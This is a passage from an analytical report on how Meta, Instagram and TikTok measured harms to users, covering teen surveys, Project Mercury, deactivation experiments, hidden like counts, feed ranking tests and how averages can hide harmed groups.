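The survey relied on what people reported, and nobody checked their answers against the messages they had received. The question about unwanted sexual advances didn't define the term, so a clumsy compliment and a demand for nude photographs could both count. For some purposes this is a strength, since only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted. But we can't tell from the 13% figure how many of the incidents were crimes or how many came from adults.

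The results by age have a further weakness, because age was the last question and only 67.5% of respondents reached it. Only people who had a bad experience had to answer follow-up questions first. If they gave up more often than others, the survey would underestimate the rates for each age group. Some respondents may also have lied about their age.

The age groups began at 13, so the results don't cover younger children. Béjar told a federal jury that he had found "tens of thousands" of children under 13 on Instagram, according to *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026). He said Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for detecting them. Meta rejects the claims in that case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists several methods Meta has used to find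 such children, including reviewing users' reports and suspending Facebook accounts whose owners tried to change their birth date to one under 13. Béjar could still be right, because a company can remove children's accounts without measuring how many remain.

### Meta's reply

*Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress* (Ortutay, 2023) quotes Meta's response to Béjar's Senate testimony. Meta said that surveys like these were one part of its safety work and had led to features such as comment warnings and anonymous notifications of potentially hurtful content. It said it had also introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, and that it shows people less "problematic or low quality" content even when that content breaks no rule.

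This is a fair answer to the claim that Meta ignored everything outside its rules. But we can't tell from the number of tools whether they worked, and the statement doesn't include any change in the survey results. Showing a post to fewer people also doesn't stop a stranger from sending a private message. In 2022 Meta added reminders to be respectful in messages, but only people sending a message request to a creator saw them, so they didn't protect most teenagers.

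State attorneys general accuse Meta of promoting its prevalence figures while "suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view", according to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025). One disputed statement is Zuckerberg's description of the company's prevalence reports as a "model", which Meta argued was an opinion protected by the First Amendment. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the deception claims before trial but did not decide whether Zuckerberg's statement was deceptive.

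The states' argument is stronger on what the public would infer from the figures than on the figures themselves. A parent who reads that bullying makes up 0.05% of views may reasonably conclude that a child is unlikely to see it. Meta had survey results that suggested otherwise and could have published them beside the official figure.

### Publishing the results every quarter

Béjar wants the law to require surveys from any social media service that many teenagers use. Companies would ask a representative sample of teenagers what had happened to them in the past seven days, using questions much like BEEF's. They would publish the results every quarter, broken down by age, gender and place, and say where in the app each kind of harm occurred. He argues that Meta's staff work on whatever the company measures, and that "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist" for Meta.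 A 2026 settlement, covered in a later section, requires Meta to evaluate harmful experiences.

He also proposes that companies publish how many people start to report something, how many give up at each step, and how many reports lead to removal. Under his proposal, at least 90% of teenagers should agree that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps, and companies that fall short would pay a penalty.

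Some evidence suggests that better tools can change what teenagers do. Béjar's team at Facebook worked with Yale researchers to redesign the reporting process for 13- and 14-year-olds, who associated the word "report" with getting into trouble. The new version began with "This post is a problem" and asked how the post made them feel. Over several rounds of changes, the share who completed the process rose from 11% to 82%. In an early comparison, 43% of those with more serious problems contacted a trusted adult, up from 19% under the old process, although users were no more satisfied. More teenagers sought help, but these results don't show whether the redesign reduced the number who needed it.

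For the same reason, the 90% target shouldn't be the main one. Every teenager might know how to respond to an unwanted advance while the number of advances stayed the same. A limit on the share of teenagers who receive unwanted advances would address the harm more directly, and Instagram could use it as a red line when testing a new messaging feature.

A public survey target would also tempt companies to soften the wording or survey people less likely to have had bad experiences that week. Regulators could fix the questions and the sampling method, and auditors could check the results, as EY did for Meta's enforcement figures. The sample wouldn't have to be enormous, since 1,000 randomly chosen teenagers would be enough to estimate a rate of 13% to within about two percentage points. A sample of 17,000 would narrow that to half a point. In 2026 Meta moved its integrity reports from quarterly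 to twice-yearly.

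## What happened when the product was changed or taken away?

Instagram's survey could show how many teenagers had a bad experience in a given week, but not whether Instagram left them more depressed than they would otherwise have been. To learn that, a company has to change the product for randomly chosen people or take it away from them, then measure their well-being afterwards. Meta did this several times between 2018 and 2020, and some of the results became public only through leaks and lawsuits.

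### Why a two-week test can mislead

A short A/B test measures people's first reaction to a change. Over the following months they form habits, get tired of things or leave, and the result can reverse.

Advertising on a search engine is a simple example:

revenue = searches × ads per search × chance of a click on each ad × price per click

Suppose a company shows 20% more ads and tests the effect for two weeks. People click on ads at their usual rate during the test, so revenue rises by 20%. If the company keeps the change, people learn to ignore the ads over the next few months, and the click rate falls by a quarter. Revenue is then 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times its old level, a 10% loss that the two-week test missed.

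Google calls this learning "ads blindness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how the company measured it. One group sees more ads for a long period while another sees the normal number. Google then shows both groups the same number of ads. If the first group still clicks less, the difference must come from what it learned. After experiments of this kind in 2013, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

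A social media company could measure habits in the same way. It could give one group of users autoplay for six months, then switch the feature off. If that group still opened the app at two in the morning more often than other users did, the feature had changed their habits. Google had a financial reason to run its experiments, because ads blindness costs it money. A company has less reason to look for a habit that keeps its users awake and brings in more visits.

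When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but their visits gradually rose past the old level. This was probably because people take less notice of notifications when they get too many. A team that judged the change after two weeks would have dropped it. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's quality terms, both described earlier, followed the same pattern. These examples may be unrepresentative, because a company is more likely to publicise a change that was good for users and eventually increased visits than one that was good for users but permanently reduced them.

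People who leave can also distort a result. Suppose 1,000 people get a new feed, and 900 rate it 4 out of 5 while 100 rate it 1, for an average of 3.7. If those 100 then quit, a survey of the remaining users gives an average of 4.0, and the feed seems to have improved. To avoid this, the company has to keep surveying everyone it originally gave the feed to, including the people who quit, and a survey inside the app won't reach them.

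Companies can run an experiment for years when they want to. Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* how Facebook kept ads out of the feeds of a random group of users for nine years. Researchers used payments for leaving Facebook to estimate how much people valued it, and found no significant difference between users with and without ads, according to *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Facebook gave up the revenue from those feed ads for the whole period, so it could also have afforded to leave a group without late-night notifications for a year.

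### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment that staff called Project Mercury. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who carried on as normal. Researchers call this a deactivation experiment. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, the team planned to combine survey answers with activity logs from both apps and records of smartphone use.

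Much of what the public knows about Mercury comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for US school districts filed in their case against Meta and other companies. The internal documents it quotes describe Mercury as one of Meta's first attempts to measure cause and effect in people's lives, and as much better designed than outside studies.

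In the team's pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta then ended the project, saying that negative news coverage of the company had biased the participants' answers. Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Nick Clegg, who ran the company's public affairs, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were harmful.

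Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In posts quoted by LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he wrote that the pilot was meant to test whether the researchers could stop participants' expectations from affecting their answers. They couldn't, he said, so Meta did not go on to the next stage. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

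This explanation is hard to judge without the documents, which were not public when the brief appeared. The brief omits the number of participants in the pilot and the size of the improvements. The reported result covers only Facebook, although the plan included Instagram. Reuters issued a correction removing a reference to Instagram from the opening of *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

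The brief also cites an internal study from December 2020, which mentioned an experiment in which a one-month break from Facebook improved people's well-being. This may not be separate evidence from inside Meta, because the description also fits an academic experiment that was public by then.

### What participants expect

A study that asks people to quit Facebook can't use a placebo, as a drug trial can, because participants know whether they have quit. Someone who has read for years that social media makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away because she expects to, or because she thinks the researchers want to hear it. Trials that ask people to use or avoid a chatbot have the same problem.

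Stone's explanation has some support from research by Meta staff and academics. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues combined survey answers from 29,284 people in 15 countries with records of their time on Facebook. Time spent had no significant association with well-being among people who thought Facebook was good for them and for society, but more time was associated with lower well-being among those who thought it was bad.

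But the beliefs may be correct. A woman who has noticed that an hour on Facebook leaves her feeling worse will believe it is bad for her, and will feel better when she stops. Facebook's effect on her then explains both her belief and her improvement. If Mercury's pilot found most of the benefit among people with negative views of Facebook, that would fit both Stone's explanation and real harm to those people.

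Meta could have separated the effect of the break from the effect of expecting it to help by randomising what participants expected. Before the break, it could have told half of them about research suggesting that quitting helps, and the other half about research suggesting that it doesn't. Expectations would explain most of the improvement if only the first half felt better, but little of it if both halves improved about equally.

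A company, unlike most outside researchers, can also change the product without announcing it, for instance by sending fewer notifications at night, and then survey people who don't know they are in an experiment. This can't measure the effect of the whole product, but it largely avoids the expectation problem and tests a change the company could launch. It also raises an ethical question about consent, especially if the company suspects that one version is worse for people.

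### The published experiments

The December 2020 study may have been referring to an experiment conducted around the 2018 US midterm elections. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, then randomly chose some of them to do so. Those who quit reported slightly higher well-being and spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and they still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

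Two years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and a larger team ran the biggest deactivation experiment so far, this time with Meta. They paid the control group $25 to leave the platform for one week and the other group $150 to leave for six weeks (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*). Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, which should have reduced the difference in expectations between the groups, though people who quit for longer may still have expected more.

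| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Time away for control group | Improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,743 recruited | 4 weeks | None | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 0.041 |

The 2018 figure comes from a broader set of questions than the 2020 figure, so the two are only roughly comparable. In 2020 the researchers asked people how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers.

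#### What 0.06 standard deviations means

If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. On the original questions, the effects amount to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025).

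Allcott and colleagues compare the effect of quitting Facebook with other differences in emotional state. The average psychological intervention in a large review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, about five times as much as quitting Facebook did. Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than Democrats after adjusting for other characteristics. A different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

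Reason (2025) concluded that the study found little evidence that social media hurts its users. This is reasonable for Instagram, where the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested. It is too dismissive of the Facebook effect, which was small but unlikely to be due to chance. A small average can also hide a larger effect on fewer people. If 6% of users improved by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, the average improvement would still be 0.06 standard deviations. Further analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25 and the Facebook effect from people over 35, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

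Effects this small need large samples. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 4,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.041 takes about 9,300. Asking participants questions before the experiment can reduce these numbers. A pilot with a few hundred people would usually miss an effect of 0.06, so a clear result from a small pilot would suggest either a larger effect or some bias. This is one reason Mercury's sample size matters.

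#### Why the estimates may be too low or too high

App records from the 2020 experiment show that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram result therefore mostly compares Instagram with other apps. If a woman replaced Instagram with TikTok and felt no better, the experiment would record no effect, even if both apps were making her unhappy.

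The timing of the survey may also have weakened the result. Accounts came back on 4 November, but the researchers collected answers until 18 November. Someone who replied on the last day was describing the previous four weeks, and she had her account back for two of them.

Other problems could have made the effect look larger. The answers were self-reported, and the participants, who were willing to leave for $25 a week, may have benefited more from leaving than other people would. Northeastern Global News notes that the dropout rate also differed between the groups, although Allcott and colleagues found little sign that this affected the results.

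All participants were adults, so the study gives no direct evidence about the teenagers at the centre of the lawsuits. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm to that age group is large enough to change whole populations. The small effects found in adults don't rule this out.

The larger experiment also bears on the dispute over Mercury. The brief dates the pilot's results to September 2020, and Meta began deactivating accounts for the academic study on the 23rd of that month. Meta was therefore willing to take part in a deactivation experiment, although that experiment couldn't fully rule out expectation effects either. The agreement also gave the academics control of the analysis and denied Meta the power to block publication, terms that a company trying to prevent all such research would hardly have accepted. But the study's main purpose was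 to measure political effects, and the findings on emotional state came out only in April 2025.

### Hiding like counts

In Project Daisy, Meta tested hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who posted it. The aim was to relieve teenagers' anxiety about how many likes they got, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a draft discussion paper published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Internal documents suggest that Meta also hoped to improve its reputation.

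When Facebook and Instagram tested hiding like counts, likes became less important to teenagers, but measures of revenue and engagement fell. Overall well-being did not measurably change, according to a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg that the Wall Street Journal later described. In May 2021 Meta gave users the option to hide like counts, but left it off by default. The test described earlier, from the Massachusetts lawsuit, suggests that very few people would turn it on.

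The lack of a change in well-being is weak evidence that hiding likes doesn't help. A girl who worries about how many likes her photo gets worries partly about what her friends will see. If Instagram hides the counts on other people's posts from a random 5% of users, including her, about 95% of her followers still see the count on her photo. Instagram would have learned more by hiding the counts for everyone at some schools and comparing those students with students at other schools.

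Even then, answers to a general question about well-being might not have changed, because likes are a small part of a teenager's life. Questions about anxiety after posting, or about deleting photos that got too few likes, would have been more sensitive. The fall in the importance of likes suggests that Daisy did something useful. The evidence can't show whether Meta made Daisy optional because it reduced revenue, because it left the well-being results unchanged, or because some users liked seeing the counts.

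### Feeds without ranking

In February 2018, shortly after the launch of MSI, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users, about a million people. According to a leaked report on the test, these users hid 50% more posts, saw more posts from groups, and engaged less with what they saw. They also scrolled further and so saw more ads, which made Facebook more money.

Facebook kept ranking anyway. People were probably scrolling further to find something they liked, and many might have given up after a few months. The 50% rise in hidden posts is good evidence that removing ranking made the feed worse for those users in the short term. It is weaker evidence that the ranking formula of the time was good, since a different formula might have worked better.

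The experiment with academics in 2020 involved far fewer people but lasted three months and measured political attitudes. Around the time of the election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their hostility to the other party, positions on political issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

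Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, presented these and other results from the project as more evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. The experiment does count against the idea that a ranked feed quickly makes ordinary users more hostile and that switching to a chronological one would quickly reverse this.

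The experiment is much weaker evidence about what years of ranked feeds had already done. By September 2020, most participants had used such a feed for years, and they kept the friends and pages they had chosen during that time. People's opinions of the parties are also hard to change during an election campaign. After the election, Facebook took emergency measures that reduced misinformation in the normal feed, so the control group's feed was safer than usual for part of the experiment.

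A chronological feed also changes several things at once. This one reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the two effects might have cancelled out. Another experiment changed only the amount of untrustworthy content. For three months, researchers cut what more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% (AdNews' *STUDY*, 2026). They found no measurable change in polarization or in belief in false claims, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. This makes it less likely that the extra untrustworthy content in the chronological feed offset a benefit.

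Stray and colleagues found a small fall in hostility between the parties when they tested feeds designed to reduce it. So a company that wants less hostility should probably test better formulas, not just remove the one it has.

### When everyone else stays on the platform

Most of these experiments changed the product for some people while their friends kept the old version, so the experiments can miss harms that depend on what everyone else is doing.

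Suppose an app affects a teenager's mood in three ways. If her friends use it, they meet in person less often, which lowers her mood by 6 points whether or not she uses it herself. Using it raises her mood by 4 points because it lets her keep up with them, but also lowers it by 5 points because she loses sleep and compares herself with others.

| Situation | Her mood compared with no app at all |
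|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app | −6 + 4 − 5 = −7 |
| Only she quits | −6 |
| Everyone quits | 0 |

A deactivation experiment would show that quitting improves her mood by 1 point, although the app's full effect is 7. If keeping up with friends were worth 6 points, quitting alone would make her feel worse, and the app would appear to be good for her. Allcott and colleagues say that effects could differ from those they found if, for example, many users deactivated at once.

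Facebook's early rollout avoids this problem because it opened to students at different colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so whole groups of friends got it together. A study that Allcott and colleagues cite used these dates and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so the size of the effect may not apply to later versions.

A company could run a deliberate version of this test by changing a feature for whole schools. This takes more people than assigning students individually, because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. With m students per school and a correlation of r between their scores, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large. For 500 students per school and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 6 times. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would then take about 26,000 students,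 or roughly 52 schools, in each group. Instagram could have run a test of this size on hidden like counts or late-night notifications, if it could identify which users attended each school.

Some harms can be studied with a simpler experiment. According to the school districts' brief, two-thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use of Instagram started a session from a notification. Instagram could have stopped night-time notifications for randomly chosen teenagers, even while their friends kept sending messages, then counted their visits after midnight and asked how they were sleeping. Similar tests on individuals could have shown early on whether autoplay kept people up or whether appearance-focused posts left them feeling worse.

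Comparing whole schools would help little in measuring a feed's effect on political hostility, because politicians and national publishers write for people in both groups of schools. Measuring that effect would require the comparison between countries described earlier, which is impossible if a company launches a new formula everywhere at once, as Facebook largely did with MSI.

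## Which harms did averages hide?

Suppose a change to a feed raises the well-being of 95% of users by 1 point and lowers that of the other 5% by 10 points. The average effect is:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = +0.45

Suppose a change to a feed improves the average outcome but makes 5% of users much worse off. An A/B test would show an improvement, and the company would launch the change. If the app has 100 million users, that 5% is five million people. Averages can also hide rare crises among chatbot users, which a later section covers.

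In April 2019, Meta's vice-president of research told Zuckerberg in an email that, according to growing evidence, Facebook's "average net effect" on well-being was "slightly negative". The Washington State Office of the Attorney General quoted the email after Meta agreed to unseal it. Like the small average benefit of quitting Facebook, a slightly negative average could hide serious trouble for a few people.

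### How to find the people an average hides

A company can report results separately for groups it chose before the test. Instagram's BEEF survey found large differences between age groups, so teenagers are an obvious choice. Suppose they make up 10% of users in the example above, and the change harms four in ten of them. Their average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, while adults average about +0.9.

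Separate results for each group help only if someone acts on them. When Facebook tested hiding like counts in Australia, teenagers worried less about being judged, much as they had on Instagram, but older users had never worried much about it. The research team recommended dropping the feature on Facebook because likes were "not a top concern for people", according to Harvard's *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*. Teenagers were about 5% of Facebook's users, but Facebook could have launched the feature just for them.

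Results by age won't reveal a harm if the harmed users are spread evenly across age groups. The company can then look at the users with the most exposure. Christakis (2026), an expert witness for the plaintiffs suing Meta and other companies, quotes a 2021 Meta document on Instagram's heaviest users. The top 0.1% spent more than 127 hours on the app in a month, or over four and a half hours a day. If a new feature kept these people on Instagram for another 90 minutes a day, the average for all users would rise by about five seconds.

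A guardrail metric for the most exposed 1% of users would detect this. The company would have to choose those users based on their behaviour before the test, because the change being tested could affect who is in the top 1%.

A company can also measure the same people's moods before and after a change, which can reveal harm to people who have no obvious characteristic in common. Moods also change for other reasons, so the company still needs a comparison group. Suppose mood scores fall by at least 10 points for 3% of the comparison group and 8% of the group with the new feed. The feed probably caused a severe drop in about 5% of its users, although nobody could tell exactly which ones.

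### The risk of false alarms

The more groups a company checks, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If it tests a harmless change on 20 unrelated groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the risk of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that an average can hide a harmed group and that a poorly designed search for such groups can produce unreliable findings.

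The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the 20 groups, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each. But detecting a real effect then takes about 1.9 times as many people, and small groups often have too few already. A company could instead name a few vulnerable groups in advance and set a red line for each. If it found harm in any other group, it would repeat the test on new users before deciding, so a false alarm would lead to one extra test.

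### Teenage girls and body image

The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an internal slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A slide from March 2020 gave the figure as 32%.

The figure doesn't refer to all teenage girls. Instagram had asked users whether they had experienced any of 12 issues, then asked those who had whether Instagram made the issue better, worse or neither. The 32% are girls who had already said they had body-image issues. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, published these results as Facebook's head of research:

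| Girls who reported this issue | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

If half of all girls had body-image issues, about 16% of all girls would say Instagram made those issues worse. The same confusion inflated Béjar's first figure for unwanted sexual advances.

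Raychoudhury replied that the research did not show Instagram was "toxic" for teenage girls. On 11 of the 12 issues, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. She added that the research didn't measure cause and effect, and that some of the Journal's other quotations came from focus groups with only 40 teenagers.

She is right about who the 32% were, but counting 11 good results out of 12 is also a kind of averaging, across problems instead of people. A girl who hates her body is not helped when Instagram makes another girl less lonely. The correction also makes the finding more worrying for girls with body-image issues, because more of them said Instagram made those issues worse than said it improved them.

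A similar dispute concerned suicidal thoughts. The Journal reported that among teenagers who had them, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, which is compatible with the Journal's figures. The survey had 2,605 respondents, so 1% is about 26 people, too few for a reliable estimate. But if the figure were right, it would mean 100,000 of every ten million teenage users.

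All these answers rely on teenagers' own judgement of what Instagram did to them, which could be wrong in either direction.

### Was problematic use 3% or one in eight?

Facebook researchers surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and linked their answers to four weeks of activity logs. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, reported that 3.1% had problematic use. To count, a person had to report both of these:

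- serious harm, such as "very often" or "always" losing sleep because of Facebook, or Facebook hurting their relationships "very much"
- little or no control over their time on Facebook, or being very concerned about missing posts

The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that a later internal study had estimated problematic use at 12.5% of users, which would be more than 360 million people.

| | Published paper | Later internal study |
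|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018 | 2019 |
| Countries | United States | Several |
| Definition | Serious harm together with poor control or worry about missing posts | Broader, including guilt about use |
| Result | 3.1% | 12.5% overall, about 10% in the US and 25% in India and the Philippines |

The American figures alone differ by a factor of three, so the other countries explain only part of the gap. Differences in the definition and the questions probably explain most of the rest. In notes added to the later study, its *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Meta points out that some questions assumed people had a problem. One asked how often they found it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, which could have inflated the result. Meta also warns against comparing countries, because it had done little to check that people understood the questions the same way.

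Raychoudhury (2021), in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, replied that the company had deliberately used a broad definition to learn how to help more people, and that it did this research "not in secret but in public". This was true of the 3.1% figure, which was presented at an academic conference. But according to Christakis, Moira Burke, one of the paper's authors, later told lawyers that Meta had never publicly disclosed the larger figure.

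Researchers have no agreed definition of problematic use, so neither figure is correct on its own. Cheng and colleagues call 3.1% an upper bound only in comparison with stricter definitions. Their survey missed anyone whose account was deactivated at the time, and people with problematic use were 2.6 times as likely to have deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks. To judge a product change, a company could use either definition as long as it kept the questions the same and compared randomly assigned groups.

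The published paper also shows why ordinary metrics would miss these users. They spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar people, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. If time spent follows a bell curve in both groups, and we pick one person from each at random, the person with problematic use will be the heavier user in only 58% of pairs. Satisfaction scores would mislead too, because people with problematic use rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than others did.

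A team that judged its feed by return visits would count these users as a success. The Wall Street Journal reports that they had about 15 more sessions a day than the average user. One Facebook researcher warned that a company trying to increase sessions had to avoid "creating bad experiences for vulnerable populations". A team could protect such people by counting how many users report both harm and loss of control. It could separate the results for users under 25, who were almost twice as likely as older users to have problematic use.

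### Posts close to eating disorders

Meta's best published evidence on what vulnerable teenagers saw comes from a later internal study. Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* described it in October 2025. The study covered 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Meta asked them how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and researchers then reviewed a sample of what each had seen over three months.

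They counted posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or were about disordered eating or negative body image. These posts did not break Instagram's rules.

| | 223 teens who often felt bad about their bodies | Other 926 teens |
|---|---|---|
| Posts close to eating disorders | 10.5% of what they saw | 3.3% |
| All sensitive posts, including those above | 27% | 13.6% |

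The average teenager in the study would have seen about 4.7% of the first kind. That figure describes neither group well, and the group with heavy exposure makes up almost a fifth of the sample. A prevalence measure would have missed these posts entirely.

The study linked people's answers to the content they saw, which the designers of Meta's older survey had wanted to do years before. It also found that Meta's existing automatic tools failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the tools were designed to find rule-breaking posts and Meta had only recently started to build software to detect other sensitive content. Until that software worked, Meta could have had human reviewers compare how much sensitive content the two groups in an A/B test saw.

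Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the study proved the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers on Instagram. This could be a real improvement, but we can't tell from an average how much the most exposed teenagers still saw.

### TikTok's time limit

In October 2024 a group of US states sued TikTok. Kentucky blacked out the confidential parts of its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read about 30 pages of them by copying the text and pasting it into another document.

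*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that TikTok's own research linked compulsive use to anxiety and to loss of memory formation and empathy, and found that it interfered with sleep, school and relationships. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that an internal group called TikTank described compulsive use as "rampant".

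Kentucky's most striking claim, that a TikTok user is "likely to become addicted" in less than 35 minutes, is weaker. TikTok had found that people form a habit after watching 260 videos, and the state calculated the time by assuming eight seconds per video. But many videos are longer, and a habit is not necessarily an addiction.

TikTok responded to overuse partly with a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use a day. In tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Internal documents show that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

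Even the 1.5-minute fall in average use is a poor measure of whether the tool worked. It could mean that every teenager stopped a minute and a half earlier, or that 5% of them cut their use by half an hour and the rest ignored the prompt. The second result would be valuable if those 5% had been losing sleep. TikTok could have checked which happened by counting how many teenagers still used the app for more than three hours a day or after midnight, with and without the prompt.

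TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to the company's voluntary safety features, including default screen time limits. The context could matter, since the public has seen mostly summaries and short extracts. But in TikTok's own test, the default limit had little effect on average use.

### Following one test account

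A company can also run a single test account by hand, which costs much less than using automated accounts, as researchers did on YouTube. In 2020 a TikTok employee followed several accounts with names such as "painhub" and "sadnotes", and found that the feed became mostly negative within 20 minutes. The employee reported feeling sadder after watching it.

"Carol's Journey to QAnon", an internal report from 2019, describes Facebook's best-known test of this kind. A researcher invented Carol Smith, a conservative mother in North Carolina who followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Carol had shown no interest in conspiracy theories, but within days Facebook was recommending pages and groups about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in power. Facebook later said this study of one hypothetical user had helped inform its decision to ban QAnon.

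Earlier that year, another Facebook researcher set up an account for a fictional young woman in India and followed the site's recommendations for three weeks. The account's feed filled with nationalist propaganda, false stories and pictures of dead bodies. But a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir during the test, so some of those posts were reactions to the attack. Repeating the test with a new account a few months later would have helped to separate the attack's influence from the feed's usual behaviour. Facebook said the test had led it to analyse its recommendations more rigorously.

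One test account can prove that a path through a feed's recommendations exists and show how quickly a user could follow it, but like Chaslot's YouTube figures, it can't show how many people do. The Indian account accepted Facebook's suggestions, while a real user might ignore most of them. A fictional user also has no beliefs or moods that the feed could change.

Testing with more accounts helps only partly. *Scary Feeds*, by the campaign group Accountable Tech, reports that Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five of its new test accounts for teenagers, and posts about body image or disordered eating to four of them. With so few accounts, seeing sensitive content on all five is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 48%. That rate would also apply only to accounts set up and used in the same way.

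The company can follow up on a test account's results much more easily than outsiders can. After Carol's account received QAnon recommendations, Facebook could have searched its logs for real people who joined a QAnon group through a recommendation that same month and counted how many had previously followed only mainstream conservative pages. It could also have run identical test accounts on the old and new versions of a ranking formula before every launch.

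### Did the feed cause the harm?

None of the four cases settles whether the feed caused the harm. A girl who already dislikes her body may look for dieting videos, and Instagram may then recommend more. Or Instagram may show dieting videos to a girl who had no worries about her body, and the videos may make her start to worry. Either way, a survey would find that girls who feel bad about their bodies see more of these videos. Meta's researchers said they couldn't tell which was happening.

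Both could happen to the same person. Li and colleagues describe a theory in which people choose content that suits their interests, the content changes those interests, and the changed interests affect what they choose next. Even if a girl began by searching for dieting videos herself, the recommendations that followed could make her worse.

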